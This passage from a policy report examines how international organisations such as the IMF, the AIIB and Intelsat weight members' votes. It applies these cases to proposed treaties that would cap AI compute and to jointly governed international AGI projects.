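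Respondents were more willing to accept unequal power than supporters of equal votes might expect. *Global citizens want a stronger and more democratic United Nations*, the researchers' summary in Good Authority, reports that people on average did not want to abolish vetoes. Those in China, Russia and the United States tended to support their own countries' vetoes, while people elsewhere disliked the present arrangement, but both groups favoured extending vetoes to other major countries. The least popular proposal in all six countries was to make decisions binding only on states that voluntarily accepted them, which suggests that the public cares less about national consent than governments do.

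Forethought summarises a survey by Panke, Polat and Hohlstein (2022), which found that people who work at international organisations saw organisations as worse at solving problems when decisions required consensus. This is a reason to hold votes, but it does not show whether members' votes should count equally.

Ghassim and colleagues found that people's preferences depended partly on whether their own country would gain or lose influence. Even a survey that asked directly about votes in an AI body might therefore find strong support for compute-based votes in the United States and strong opposition in India without showing which country had the better argument.

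## Whether members join, stay and accept new weights

Governments may abandon a voting rule that their citizens would have accepted. The aims of getting powerful states to join, keeping weak ones in, securing compliance and re-weighting the votes can also conflict. For example, a veto over any compute cap would make the United States more likely to join, but it would give other members less reason to stay, and the United States could use it to block later changes to its votes.

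Arguments about votes tend to be similar across very different organisations. *Reconciling Power and Equality* (O'Neill and Peleg, 2000) describes rich states demanding more power because they pay more, while poor states appeal to sovereign equality. A body can last without either side winning this argument, as long as each gets enough to make membership worthwhile.

### Decision costs and the risk of exploitation

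Posner and Sykes (2014), in *Voting Rules in International Organizations*, find every major voting system unsatisfactory. They blame this less on the great powers than on the difficulty of designing a system that lets members decide efficiently and also protects each member's legitimate interests.

Passages that Forethought quotes describe the choice of a voting threshold as a trade-off between *decision costs* and *exploitation costs*. Decision costs are the time and concessions needed to gather enough votes, and exploitation costs are the losses of outvoted members. In a body of 20 members with one vote each, a simple majority of 11 can overrule the other nine. If a decision needs 17 votes, the majority can overrule at most three members, but any four can block it. Under unanimity, no member can be overruled, but every member can hold out for a concession.

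In March 2011, Turkey held up NATO's planning for the air campaign in Libya because it disagreed with France about who should control the operation. Within about two weeks the allies had agreed and NATO was in command, so unanimity can work fairly quickly when members badly want a decision.

Weighting the votes does not get rid of exploitation costs. It mostly moves them from large members to small ones.

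Posner and Sykes predict that similar states will choose lower voting thresholds, since members who want much the same things lose little when they are outvoted. They expect the same of states that care more about the future, which tend to be rich, so organisations of rich states should have lower thresholds than organisations that include poor ones. The evidence only partly supports this. The OECD, whose members are 38 developed countries, decides by unanimity. The European Union extended majority voting to more subjects while it was admitting poorer and less similar members.

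A compute cap would burden some states much more than others, so Posner and Sykes's theory predicts a voting rule close to unanimity. But the time and effort needed to reach a decision matter more for compute than for most subjects, because the body may have to lower its limit within weeks if companies find ways to train dangerous models with a tenth of the computation.

Many organisations set different thresholds for different decisions, as the IMF does. A compute body could require near-unanimity to adopt a cap and a simple majority to adjust it. But members would dispute what counts as an adjustment, since even a small change to the cap could matter a great deal to one of them.

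### How 266 organisations vote

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) covers the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations founded between 1944 and 2005. About 45 percent began with majority voting and equal votes, 35 percent with unanimity and 20 percent with weighted votes. New organisations with weighted votes have been noticeably rarer since the late 1970s.

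The researchers then estimated how an organisation's traits change the chance that it has a particular rule. The figures below are for an organisation of average size with none of the other traits in the table.

| Trait | Rule it makes more likely | Increase (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Bank or fund | Weighted | 76 |
| Regulates a single commodity | Weighted | 30 |
| A major power among the founders | Weighted | 8 |
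| Deals with international security | Unanimity | 48 |
| Other economic organisation | Unanimity | 36 |

Unanimity also becomes less likely as the number of founders grows. With five founders and none of these traits, the chance of unanimity is about one half. With 15 founders it is about a quarter. With more than 40 it is close to zero, and the chance of majority voting is over 90 percent. The founders' level of democracy made no significant difference.

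Blake and Payton argue that weighted voting arises because some organisations are useless without particular members. A bank needs depositors, and a body that tries to steer the price of a commodity needs the countries that produce and buy most of it. Those countries can demand extra votes as a condition of joining. Where a powerful state cannot get extra votes, it may settle for a veto. Australia was the only developed country among the founders of the International Bauxite Association in the 1970s, and it got the others to accept a unanimity rule.

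A compute body would fit several rows of the table. It would regulate the use of one product, AI chips, which points to weighted votes. It would also deal with international security, which points to unanimity, and its founders would have to include major powers. The figures cannot simply be added up, so negotiators cannot use them to predict the voting rule. The rule for a standards body is easier to predict, because a large organisation without deposits or a commodity to manage would normally have equal votes, as ISO does.

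These correlations are weak evidence about stability. Blake and Payton recorded the rule each organisation started with, not whether members later left or disobeyed. Their data also leave out bodies that were never created because the founders could not agree on votes, and those failures would be the best evidence of what powerful states refuse to accept. The apparent preference for weighted voting in banks may arise partly because deposits are easy to measure. The data also group consensus with unanimity.

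Blake and Payton argue, without measuring compliance, that a decision every member has approved needs little enforcement, while small members of a weighted body have little reason to carry out decisions they opposed and could not influence. Large members then have to persuade them with money or threats. This weakness may matter less for compute than for loans. In a body weighted by compute, the states with the most votes would also be the ones that had to shut down training runs, so the members whose compliance mattered most would have had the most say. Small states would still need a reason to comply, because a company facing a cap at home could look for a small state willing to host its data centre.

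### The right to leave

A state that expects to lose votes can protect itself by making sure it can leave. In *Insuring the weak*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans looked for exit clauses in the founding treaties of 264 organisations, using a slightly adjusted and extended version of Blake and Payton's data.

| Voting rule | Organisations | With an exit clause | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | 94 | 39 | 41% |
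| Majority | 122 | 70 | 57% |
| Weighted | 48 | 37 | 77% |

They explain the pattern with a simple model. Suppose a state with no veto gains 10 units from membership, but would lose 4 units in reputation and adjustment if it left without a legal right to do so. A majority can then push through policies that harm the state by up to 14 units before leaving becomes the better choice. At that limit, the state is 4 units worse off than if it had never joined, so a state that foresees this stays out.

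If a state can leave freely, the majority can take at most 10 from it, because the state will leave if membership makes it worse off. A state with a veto keeps the full 10. In the model, the majority therefore prefers offering an exit clause over a veto. Real majorities seldom take this much, partly because they cannot be sure how much a member will tolerate.

*How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) quotes a US State Department adviser involved in founding the IMF, who thought that the right to withdraw protected small nations. He argued that countries with large votes would use them with more restraint because they knew small members could leave. Few members have left. Poland did so in 1950, Cuba in 1964 and Indonesia in 1965, and Poland and Indonesia later rejoined. The IMF has therefore done well at keeping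 its members, though its loans also give them a reason to stay.

The "weak" state in the model is any member that expects to be outvoted, even if it is rich or large. In a body with equal votes, it could be the United States.

The model also includes what a state gains by leaving while the others keep the rules. This gain is roughly zero for a bank but could be very large for a compute cap, since the cap would then restrain only the other states' companies. If membership is worth 10 units and this gain is 12, the state leaves even if the majority takes nothing from it. So an exit clause that reassures small states in a lending body could undo a compute cap if states with large AI industries could use it freely.

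Daßler and colleagues suggest that exit clauses could include special penalties for powerful members. For compute rules, a long notice period with inspections until it ends would also help, since the other members could prepare before the departing state began a large training run. Neither measure would stop a government that had decided to break the treaty openly.

### Changing votes at the IMF

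The IMF has had weighted votes for long enough to show how hard they are to change. Basic votes, which members share equally, make up 5.502 percent of the total. The rest follow each member's quota, which is the amount it pays in and also affects how much it can borrow. If q is a member's share of all quotas and there are 191 members, its share of the votes is

0.94498 × q + 0.05502 / 191

The United States has about 17.4 percent of the quotas, which gives it 16.4 percent of the total vote. Its basic votes add 0.03 percentage points, bringing its share to just under 16.5 percent. Tuvalu has roughly 1,450 basic votes but only 25 votes from its quota, under the quotas that took effect in 2016.

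A poor country cannot easily buy more influence in the IMF. Druschke and Nievas (2026) found that the same voting power costs low-income countries 26 times as much as it costs rich ones, relative to the size of their economies. They calculated that high-income countries hold 70 percent of the votes.

Changing quotas requires 85 percent of the votes. No member's quota can change without its consent, so in practice a member loses quota share only when other members' quotas grow faster than its own. By the formula above, the United States would keep its veto over quota changes until its quota share fell to about 15.8 percent.

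The IMF must review quotas at least every five years. The fourteenth review ended in December 2010 with an agreement to double total quotas and move more than 6 percent of quota shares to emerging and developing countries and others whose shares were too small. China's vote share would rise from 3.8 to about 6 percent, making it the third-largest member. The reform was due by October 2012 but took effect only in January 2016, because the US Congress did not approve it until December 2015.

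A large majority of governments had agreed to new voting weights at the IMF, but the US Congress held them up for five years. The United States stood to lose only about a quarter of a percentage point of the vote and would keep its veto, so this loss does not explain much of the delay. Some members of Congress objected to committing more money to the IMF, or to the loans it had made in Europe.

| Review | Agreed | Effect on vote shares |
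|---|---|---|
| Fourteenth | December 2010 | Shift towards emerging and developing countries, in force January 2016 |
| Fifteenth | February 2020 | None; quotas unchanged |
| Sixteenth | December 2023 | Essentially none; all quotas to rise by 50 percent |
| Seventeenth | Due by December 2028 | To be negotiated |

Petróczy dates the sixteenth quota increase from the end of 2024, but in November of that year the IMF extended the deadline for members to consent because too few had done so. The start date makes little difference to the balance of power, since raising every quota by the same percentage leaves vote shares unchanged. The shares in 2026 are still much as they were in 2016. In 2023 the governors asked for proposals by June 2025 on how to realign the shares, possibly with a new formula.

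The IMF uses its existing formula only as a starting point for bargaining. If members applied it strictly, many votes would shift. China's share would roughly double, and the United States could lose its veto. Petróczy cites a 2024 analysis by Hung Tran, which found that actual shares still differed substantially from those the formula produced.

Members have found it easier to change thresholds than to take the veto away from the United States. When the IMF was founded, the United States had about a third of the votes, and amendments needed 80 percent. As its share fell towards 20 percent, members preserved its veto by raising the threshold to 85 percent, which took effect in 1978. The World Bank did the same in 1989, when Japan was gaining votes. These changes kept the United States content in both organisations while its share of the votes fell by half, but they also made every later reform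 harder.

The World Bank has re-weighted its votes somewhat more readily than the IMF. In 2010 it moved about three percentage points of voting power to developing and transition countries, and China's share rose from 2.8 to 4.4 percent. A 2018 agreement raised China's share again. Since 2016 the Bank has also had a formula based 80 percent on the size of a country's economy and 20 percent on its contributions to the fund for the poorest countries. As at the IMF, members use the formula as a guide in negotiations but are not bound by it.

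### The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank

In October 2013, while the IMF reform was stalled in the US Congress, China proposed a new development bank. China then had 3.8 percent of the votes in the IMF and about 12 percent of the world economy. The new bank, the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, opened in January 2016, the same month the IMF reform took effect. The usual explanation is that China set up a rival institution because it was tired of waiting for a larger share of IMF votes.

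China evidently objected to its share of the votes rather than to weighted voting, since it chose weighted votes when it could set the rule for the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank. It has about 26 percent of the bank's votes, and the most important decisions need 75 percent, so it can veto them, as the United States can in the IMF. The bank also gives members basic votes, and founders some extra ones. Forethought notes that Britain, with around 3 percent of the votes, and the Netherlands, with around 1 percent, joined anyway. The United States and Japan stayed out.

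| Organisation | China's share of votes around 2016 |
|---|---|
| World Bank (main lending arm) | Just under 5% |
| Asian Development Bank | 5.5% |
| IMF | 6.1% |
| New Development Bank | 20% |
| Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank | About 26% |

The New Development Bank complicates this, because China accepted the same number of votes as each of its co-founders, Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa, although its economy was larger than theirs combined. The bank was founded at about the same time, so the voting rule seems to have depended on which countries China needed as members. India would probably not have joined a bank of five that China controlled.

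China had other reasons to found the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank besides frustration over votes. Asia needed far more roads, ports and power stations than existing lenders could finance, and China had savings to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad. Basing the bank in Beijing also brought prestige. China would have had most of these motives even if Congress had approved the IMF reform promptly. The bank lends for infrastructure and does not rescue governments in a financial crisis, so it competes more with the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank than with the IMF.

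The political scientist Phillip Lipscy argues more generally in *Renegotiating the World Order* (2017) that organisations adjust more readily to rising members that have good alternatives. Development lending is competitive because any government with money can make loans. Rescuing countries from financial crises works better when nearly everyone belongs to one large fund, so a dissatisfied member of the IMF has no comparable alternative. Japan's rise in the late twentieth century fits his argument. Japan became the World Bank's second-largest shareholder in the mid-1980s but reached joint second place in the IMF only in the early 1990s.

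On this account, China could build a rival bank because entry was easy, and the threat of such rivals should also make the World Bank quicker to reform. The World Bank's reforms and the IMF's differ modestly, which is consistent with this account, but a comparison of two organisations is weak evidence.

China stayed in both older organisations after it founded the new bank, which has financed many projects jointly with the World Bank. A borrower can also take money from several lenders, so a second bank does little harm to the first. A rival compute body might do great harm to the original treaty. If an under-weighted member founded one that allowed larger training runs, companies would have a reason to move to its member states, and the original cap would become hard to maintain. By Lipscy's reasoning, the states most likely to get new weights would be those that could make or buy chips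 outside the treaty, whether or not they had the best claim to more weight.

### American withdrawals since 2025

The United States gave notice in January 2025 that it would leave the World Health Organization, and left a year later. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, at the end of 2026. In January 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the country to withdraw from 66 organisations, 31 of them connected with the UN.

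The United States did not leave the IMF, where it still has the largest vote, according to Petróczy's 2026 figures. In April 2025 the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the United States would stay in the IMF and the World Bank and try to increase its influence there. Project 2025, a conservative plan for a second Trump presidency, had recommended leaving both.

Whether the United States seems to stay where its votes count for more depends on which organisations are compared. It does if the comparison covers only the WHO, where it has one vote among more than 190, and the IMF, where it has a veto.

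| American decision | Equal votes or consensus | Weighted votes |
|---|---|---|
| Announced or ordered withdrawal | WHO, UNESCO, UN climate convention | International Tropical Timber Organization |
| Not on the January 2026 list | ITU, International Atomic Energy Agency, International Civil Aviation Organization | IMF, World Bank |

The United States stayed in several bodies where each member has one vote, and ordered withdrawal from at least one where votes are weighted. Subject matter distinguishes the bodies it kept from those it decided to leave better than voting rules do. Many of the 66 organisations it decided to leave worked on climate, migration, gender or other subjects that the administration opposed. Those it kept help aircraft to cross borders, allocate radio frequencies or watch for nuclear weapons.

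Weighted votes may still have helped keep the United States in the IMF and the World Bank. Bessent complained that both spent too much effort on climate, gender and social issues, which was similar to the administration's objections to the organisations it left. As a large shareholder, the United States could expect its complaints to influence the two institutions. It also has other advantages there, including headquarters in Washington and loans that serve its foreign policy at a fraction of the cost of lending alone, so the effect of its votes is hard to isolate.

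Counting exits would not settle the question either. Fewer than one in five of the organisations that Daßler and colleagues studied have weighted votes, so most withdrawals would be from unweighted bodies even if governments ignored the voting rule. A better test would compare organisations that do similar work under different rules, but there are few such pairs.

This is fairly encouraging for an AI standards body. The United States has tolerated equal votes in technical organisations whose work its companies need. A compute cap is closer to the subjects the country has withdrawn from, because the cap would restrain an industry the administration wants to promote. Extra votes might not be enough to persuade the United States to stay.

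### Re-weighting when compute shares change quickly

IMF reviews are slow even for weights based mostly on GDP, since countries' GDP rankings seldom change within a few years. Compute shares can change much faster. China's estimated share of AI supercomputing doubled between 2019 and 2022 and then fell again, all in less time than the IMF took to put its 2010 reform into effect.

Suppose a state starts with 10 percent of the world's compute and triples it every year, while everyone else's compute doubles. The next table compares votes recalculated each year from the previous year's figures with votes that stay fixed until members agree on a review.

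| Years since founding | State's share of compute | Votes under an annual formula | Votes if no review has taken effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14% | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 46% | 36% | 10% |
| 10 | 86% | 81% | 10% |

Few states could keep this up for ten years, but even after five the state has nearly half the compute and only a tenth of the votes. If a review starts only then and takes another five years to come into force, as the IMF's did, the weights will be badly out of date before they change.

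An *automatic formula* updates voting weights without a new agreement each time. The Council of the European Union uses one for population shares. It updates the figures every year, and when Britain left in 2020, the other members' shares adjusted without a new treaty. Under the earlier Treaty of Nice, governments bargained over each country's number of votes and had to bargain again whenever members joined. Intelsat, an organisation that ran communications satellites, also regularly recalculated members' shares, based on their use of the system.

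Compute figures are harder to check than population figures and change faster, so a member could gain or lose a veto from one year to the next. Averaging over three years would make the votes steadier. If the figures were up to date, the state in the example would then have about 20 percent of the votes in the third year but 27 percent of the compute. Longer averages would bring back the delay the formula was meant to avoid.

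The more serious difficulty is that the states with the most votes at the founding can foresee that a formula might later reduce their share. The United States would probably not sign a treaty under which Chinese investment could remove its veto without its consent. Daßler and colleagues argue that declining powers should get some compensation for lost influence, such as a special veto or senior posts in the secretariat. A guaranteed veto would make a treaty with a formula easier to sign, but much less would then depend on the formula.

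*Scheduled reviews* are easier to agree to because they commit nobody to a result, but for the same reason they may achieve nothing. The IMF's fifteenth review changed no quotas. The UN Charter provided for members to consider a general review conference at the General Assembly's tenth annual session. In 1955 they decided to hold one at an appropriate time but never did, and the five permanent members of the Security Council still have the vetoes they received in 1945. When a review fails, the old weights remain, so members with more votes than they would get today can keep them by waiting.

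A *sunset clause* reverses this by making the weights, or the whole treaty, expire on a fixed date unless members renew them. An under-weighted state can then refuse to renew until it gets a better share. But a state that dislikes the cap can also refuse, and if the treaty lapses, the cap no longer binds it. Companies might also buy chips and prepare large training runs in the months before the deadline, in case renewal fails. Expiry of the whole treaty is therefore a poor method for compute rules, although it may suit a voluntary standard, which a committee can withdraw or revise without much danger.

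Letting only the weights expire and keeping the cap in force would be safer. The treaty would then need to specify which votes apply if members cannot agree on new weights. If equal votes apply, states without data centres have little reason to compromise, and the large holders of compute would probably reject this at the start. If the formula applies, members whose compute has grown can wait for it to take effect, while those whose compute has shrunk have a reason to propose a compromise that leaves them better off than a deadlock would.

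Posner and Sykes favour a more radical system, called *quadratic voting*, which would do away with permanent weights. Members buy votes on each proposal, and v votes cost v² units of money. The next vote therefore costs about 2v. If each vote raises the chance of winning by p and winning is worth V to a member, it keeps buying until 2v = pV, so it buys

v = pV / 2

A member with twice as much at stake buys twice as many votes, so nobody would have to measure stakes in advance or renegotiate vote shares when stakes change.

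The derivation assumes that a unit of money is worth the same to everyone. It is worth less to the United States than to Tuvalu, so rich states would buy more votes than their stakes justified. Alliances would also distort the result. One state pays 100 units for ten votes, but two allies that buy five each pay 25 apiece, or 50 in total. Posner and Sykes accept that the system may be too new or unusual for governments to adopt any time soon. A treaty on compute seems an unlikely place to try it first, because members would suspect one another from the start.

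Among the more familiar methods, the most workable looks to be a review with a deadline, after which a formula sets the weights if members have not agreed. Members could still bargain but would gain less by stalling. The founders would have to agree to this while they were still unsure whose compute would grow fastest. The United States has by far the most compute, so it has little to gain from a formula unless it expects to fall behind or others will not join without one.

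## Votes by investment: Intelsat and proposals for a joint AI project

The United States once accepted a treaty that it expected to reduce its share of the votes. In 1964 it founded the satellite organisation Intelsat with its allies. It took more than half the votes and promised to renegotiate within a few years, by which time everyone expected its technical lead to have shrunk. In 1973 it accepted a cap of 40 percent on its share of the votes.

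Intelsat's members had votes in proportion to their investment. Some researchers now propose allocating votes or shares the same way in a jointly owned project to build advanced AI. Running such a project is a different task from limiting what states do with their own chips, so a voting rule that suits one may not suit the other.

### How Intelsat set its votes

The American government probably could have built the satellite system without partners. Congress had set up a private company, Comsat, in 1962 to work with other countries on a global system. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Comsat raised $200 million from investors, as much as the treaty estimated the whole system would cost. The government wanted partners mainly because a shared system would be a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It also needed other countries to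 build ground stations, or let American companies build them.

The United States kept the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations, partly because it expected them to insist on one vote per country. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system but lacked the technology, so they bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

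Intelsat's founding treaty, reproduced in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a single percentage that set its share of costs, ownership and votes. These percentages came from forecasts of each country's satellite use, based on its international telephone traffic. Domestic calls over more than 2,000 kilometres also counted, so calls to places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico raised the American share.

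The United States started with a 61 percent share, Britain with 8.4, France and West Germany with 6.1 each, Canada with 3.75, Australia with 2.75 and Japan with 2. Twelve smaller members shared the remaining 9.9 percent. These shares would shrink as other countries joined, but newcomers could hold no more than 17 percent in total, so the American share could not fall below 61 × 0.83, or 50.6 percent. Forethought gives the starting share as 60.1 percent and the minimum as 50.5. The treaty's figure of 61 percent is more plausible, since a starting share of 60.1 percent could have fallen to 49.9.

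Intelsat's governing committee tried to decide unanimously. If it could not, a majority of the votes cast was enough for ordinary matters, so the United States could settle them alone. On 14 subjects, including the type of satellite, the budget, large contracts and the terms for new members, a decision needed at least 12.5 votes more than the largest member, the United States, held. The United States therefore had a veto, but it needed allies with at least 12.5 votes to pass a decision. For some decisions about getting the first satellites into service, this margin fell to 8.5 votes if the committee had not agreed within 60 days.

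| Members voting with the United States | Votes beyond the American share | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| Britain and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and West Germany | 14.6 | Yes | Yes |

The higher margin gave the Europeans a joint veto, because the members outside Europe and the United States had only 8.5 votes in total. After 60 days the United States could overcome that veto, but only if Canada, Australia and Japan all supported it, so Japan's 2 votes mattered as much as Canada's 3.75. Britain alone was a tenth of a vote short of giving the United States the margin it then needed, perhaps by design.

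The European veto depended on keeping the membership small, because the margins stayed fixed as new members joined. If newcomers had taken their full 17 percent, Canada, Australia and Japan would have had only about 7 votes together, too few even for the lower margin. But the newcomers could have supplied the 12.5 votes themselves, provided they all had seats on the committee. A member or group needed 1.5 percent for a seat.

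Most decisions were unanimous, so it is hard to tell how much the margins mattered. They probably affected what members were willing to agree to. A European government that expected to lose its veto after 60 days had a good reason to settle before then.

### The settlement of 1973

The founding treaty was explicitly temporary and required members to negotiate permanent arrangements, open to every member of the ITU, with a target of bringing them into force by 1 January 1970. But it kept the existing distribution of votes in place until the new agreement was ready, so the United States could benefit from delay. According to Forethought, American negotiators tried to extend the temporary arrangements for as long as possible. Talks began in February 1969, and the new agreement took effect in February 1973, three years late.

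The United States could have kept its voting majority for longer. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1971) records that the new rules needed approval from two thirds of the existing members, together holding two thirds of the voting shares. The other members held less than half the shares, so the United States must have consented to the change.

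By then the United States had got most of what it wanted. The American telephone company AT&T had planned a network of satellites in lower orbits, which would have needed expensive ground stations and served mainly rich countries. The US government preferred geostationary satellites, which stay above one point on the equator and can serve simpler stations in poorer countries. Intelsat chose these and achieved worldwide coverage in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Forethought argues that the United States cared most about such early decisions and was willing to give up later influence to control them.

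The new agreement based investment shares on actual use instead of forecasts. A Board of Governors with weighted votes ran the business, and the United States could cast no more than 40 percent of them, however much it used the satellites. Substantive decisions needed either two thirds of the weighted votes, from at least four governors, or the support of all but three governors, regardless of their voting weight. The United States could block a decision under the weighted count, but not if nearly all the other governors wanted it. Comsat also had to hand over management of the system by 1979.

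Alongside the board, Intelsat had an Assembly of Parties in which each state had one vote. The agreement gave the assembly some powers, such as authorising the use of satellites for weather or navigation services, so every state had a say in the organisation's purpose. The agreement also forbade each body from interfering with the other's work. This kept the business under the investors' control, because a majority of small states could not use the assembly to overrule them on contracts.

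### Competition and the end of the Cold War

In its early years Intelsat had almost no competition. Western Europe had no rocket able to put large communications satellites into geostationary orbit until Ariane in 1979, so France and West Germany had to launch their Symphonie satellite on an American one in 1974. The Soviet Union's rival organisation, Intersputnik, stayed small. National systems appeared in the 1970s, followed by regional ones such as Europe's Eutelsat.

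American companies then challenged Intelsat too. *The Great Satellite Shootout*, by Cowhey and Aronson, describes an attack that began in March 1983, led by Orion, a small company with no satellites or known customers. In 1984, President Ronald Reagan allowed such companies to compete. The first transatlantic fibre-optic cable opened in 1988, and cables soon took over much of the telephone traffic. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

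The voting rule helps to explain how Intelsat began. It gave the United States enough control to be willing to share the project and the Europeans enough influence to accept an American majority, and the two sides reached agreement within two years of the act that created Comsat. The rule does little to explain why Intelsat stopped being an intergovernmental body. Its shares had followed use since 1973, so members with growing traffic did not have outdated votes, the problem China had at the IMF. But rich countries had cheaper alternatives, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less reason to support a system meant to win friends in poor countries.

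Losing its majority may have made the United States more willing to allow competitors to Intelsat, but it did not allow them until eleven years later. American regulators were also opening the domestic telephone market to competition at the time, so they might well have done the same for satellites regardless of the US share of Intelsat's votes.

A joint project can also weight votes by contribution without giving anyone a majority. The European Union pays about 45 percent of the cost of building ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States pay about 9 percent each. ITER's council uses weighted votes only when its members cannot reach consensus, and it must choose its director-general unanimously. Members mostly contribute components made by their own industries, so the director-general cannot choose the best supplier for each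 part. In 2024 the project postponed the start of research to 2034. Engineering problems caused much of the delay, but countries racing to build AI would still be unlikely to accept such divided control.

### Forethought's plan for an AI project

The plan closest to Intelsat is in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a self-described work in progress. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would hire one or more companies to build AGI and pay for much larger training runs than they would otherwise carry out. Forethought wants the project to have at least a short monopoly, so that its members could slow down at dangerous moments without a rival overtaking them. It also wants no single country to control the result.

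The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, would not be a founder, because its presence might keep China out. Both could join later. Votes would follow shares in the project:

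| Shareholder | Share of the project |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The eight other founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10%, half divided equally and half by population |
| Other countries, companies and individuals | 23%, sold in stages |

Countries in good standing are those that have agreed not to train the largest models themselves. They would also get limited access to the project's models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other countries would lose all AI-related trade.

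Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States, with 52 percent of the votes, could make them alone. Major decisions would include which company builds the AI, what values it has, when to release it and whether a country is in good standing. These would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. The United States could block any major decision, and so could any four founders, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany.

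The draft treaty that accompanies the plan weakens this double majority. It requires two thirds of the votes but does not mention the founders. This may be a slip, but the vote threshold alone may not restrain the United States. Companies can buy shares but have no votes, and the draft does not specify whether their shares count towards the total. It is also unclear whether the 10 percent for countries in good standing would carry votes, because the draft lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership and many of those countries would not be members.

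| Shares that carry votes | American share of the votes | Further shares needed to reach two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 52% | 14.7 |
| All except 23 bought by companies | 67.5% | None |
| All except 23 bought by companies and 10 held by countries in good standing | 77.6% | None |
| All except 10 held by countries in good standing | 57.8% | 8 |

If companies bought all 23 percent for sale and only the other 77 percent carried votes, the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, and could pass every major decision alone unless the treaty also counted founders. It could also do so on the first day, before anyone had bought the shares for sale. Other governments could prevent this by buying just over 1 percent, because the American share of the votes falls to exactly two thirds when 78 percent of the shares carry votes. But the United States would still need very little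 support from them to pass a major decision.

Intelsat avoided this problem by requiring 12.5 votes more than the largest member held. No member can meet that threshold alone, no matter how many shares carry no votes. Adopting the same rule would be a simple improvement to Forethought's draft, though the margin would have to be large enough to require support from several founders.

Forethought also proposes safeguards in case the United States ignores a vote and seizes the system. Half the project's data centres would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would encrypt the finished model and divide it among the founders, so that nobody could use it unless two thirds of them agreed. In a footnote, Forethought concedes that the Americans might not accept such switches, and suggests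 that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them.

The plan also borrows Intelsat's promise to renegotiate. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI's development or by 2045, whichever came first. This promise is less reassuring for AI than it was for satellites. In 1964 even the Americans expected their lead to shrink, so a later negotiation was likely to favour other countries. A country that controlled the first AGI might instead extend its lead, and Forethought acknowledges that the United States would then be less willing to give up influence.

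### Influence through shares in companies

A joint AI project could have investors all over the world without a new treaty. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom 2025) suggests leaving AGI development to one or more companies and encouraging people and governments everywhere to buy shares in them. The host government, probably that of the United States, would regulate these companies like any others and promise not to confiscate them. Bostrom says the existing AI industry already roughly follows this model.

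Shares would carry profits and votes, but not necessarily in the same proportion. In one example, an ordinary share has one vote, a second class has ten and a third has 1,000. Anyone could buy ordinary shares. The other two classes might be only for citizens of countries that had agreed to rules on responsible AI, with the most powerful shares going to the company's founders and other key parties. A foreign country and its citizens together could not own more than a set limit, such as 20 percent.

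The number of votes per share can matter far more than the ownership limit. Suppose a company has 900 ordinary shares with one vote each, 90 shares with ten votes and 10 with 1,000 votes. The owners of the last 10 shares would own 1 percent of the company but have 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or 85 percent. A foreign government with 180 ordinary shares would own 18 percent of the company and have 1.5 percent of the votes. Bostrom says the numbers are only illustrations and that votes should ideally be widely spread. Such arrangements are common. Alphabet and Meta, for example, sell shares to the public while small groups keep control.

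Even a majority of the shareholders could not overrule the host government. The government could block the company from releasing a product, or stop it from developing more advanced models until it met safety standards. A foreign government could also regulate the products sold on its territory and might be able to seize data centres there. Shareholders' votes would be only one source of influence, and probably not the strongest.

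### Fairness and American interests

The most obvious objection to both plans is that they exclude most of the world from control. Forethought agrees that its choice of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most people, but defends it as possibly the only feasible way to get any meaningful international control over AGI. If all countries in good standing joined the scheme, India, for example, would receive about 1 percent of the project through the shares reserved for them. Even if those shares carried votes, India would probably not have a seat on the governing board, which is for countries that have made more than 1 percent of the investment.

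Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence through shares. He compares this plan with alternatives using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone owns the same amount and 1 if one person owns everything. He estimates it at 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's shareholdings, and at 0.96 for a project owned only by Americans, in equal shares. Global share ownership is therefore somewhat less unequal than American ownership by this measure. A project that gave every person in the world an equal share would be much more equal than either, but Bostrom thinks powerful states and investors would probably refuse it. Charities and governments could also buy shares for people who cannot afford them, but they might not choose to.

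Control by one country is a harder objection for Forethought to answer, because preventing it is one of the project's main purposes. Forethought replies that without the project the United States would probably dominate AI anyway, and the other founders would have no right to block anything. That is a good reason for allies to join if the founder count and the physical safeguards survive the negotiations. Otherwise, allies would help pay for an American project and agree not to build their own.

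It is also doubtful that the United States would want to share a project it could probably carry out alone. Forethought lists several reasons it might, including lower costs, a secure supply of chips and access to foreign researchers. Allies could also threaten to withhold chipmaking machines, some of which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Forethought admits that many such threats now seem unlikely, but expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe AI is about to advance extremely quickly.

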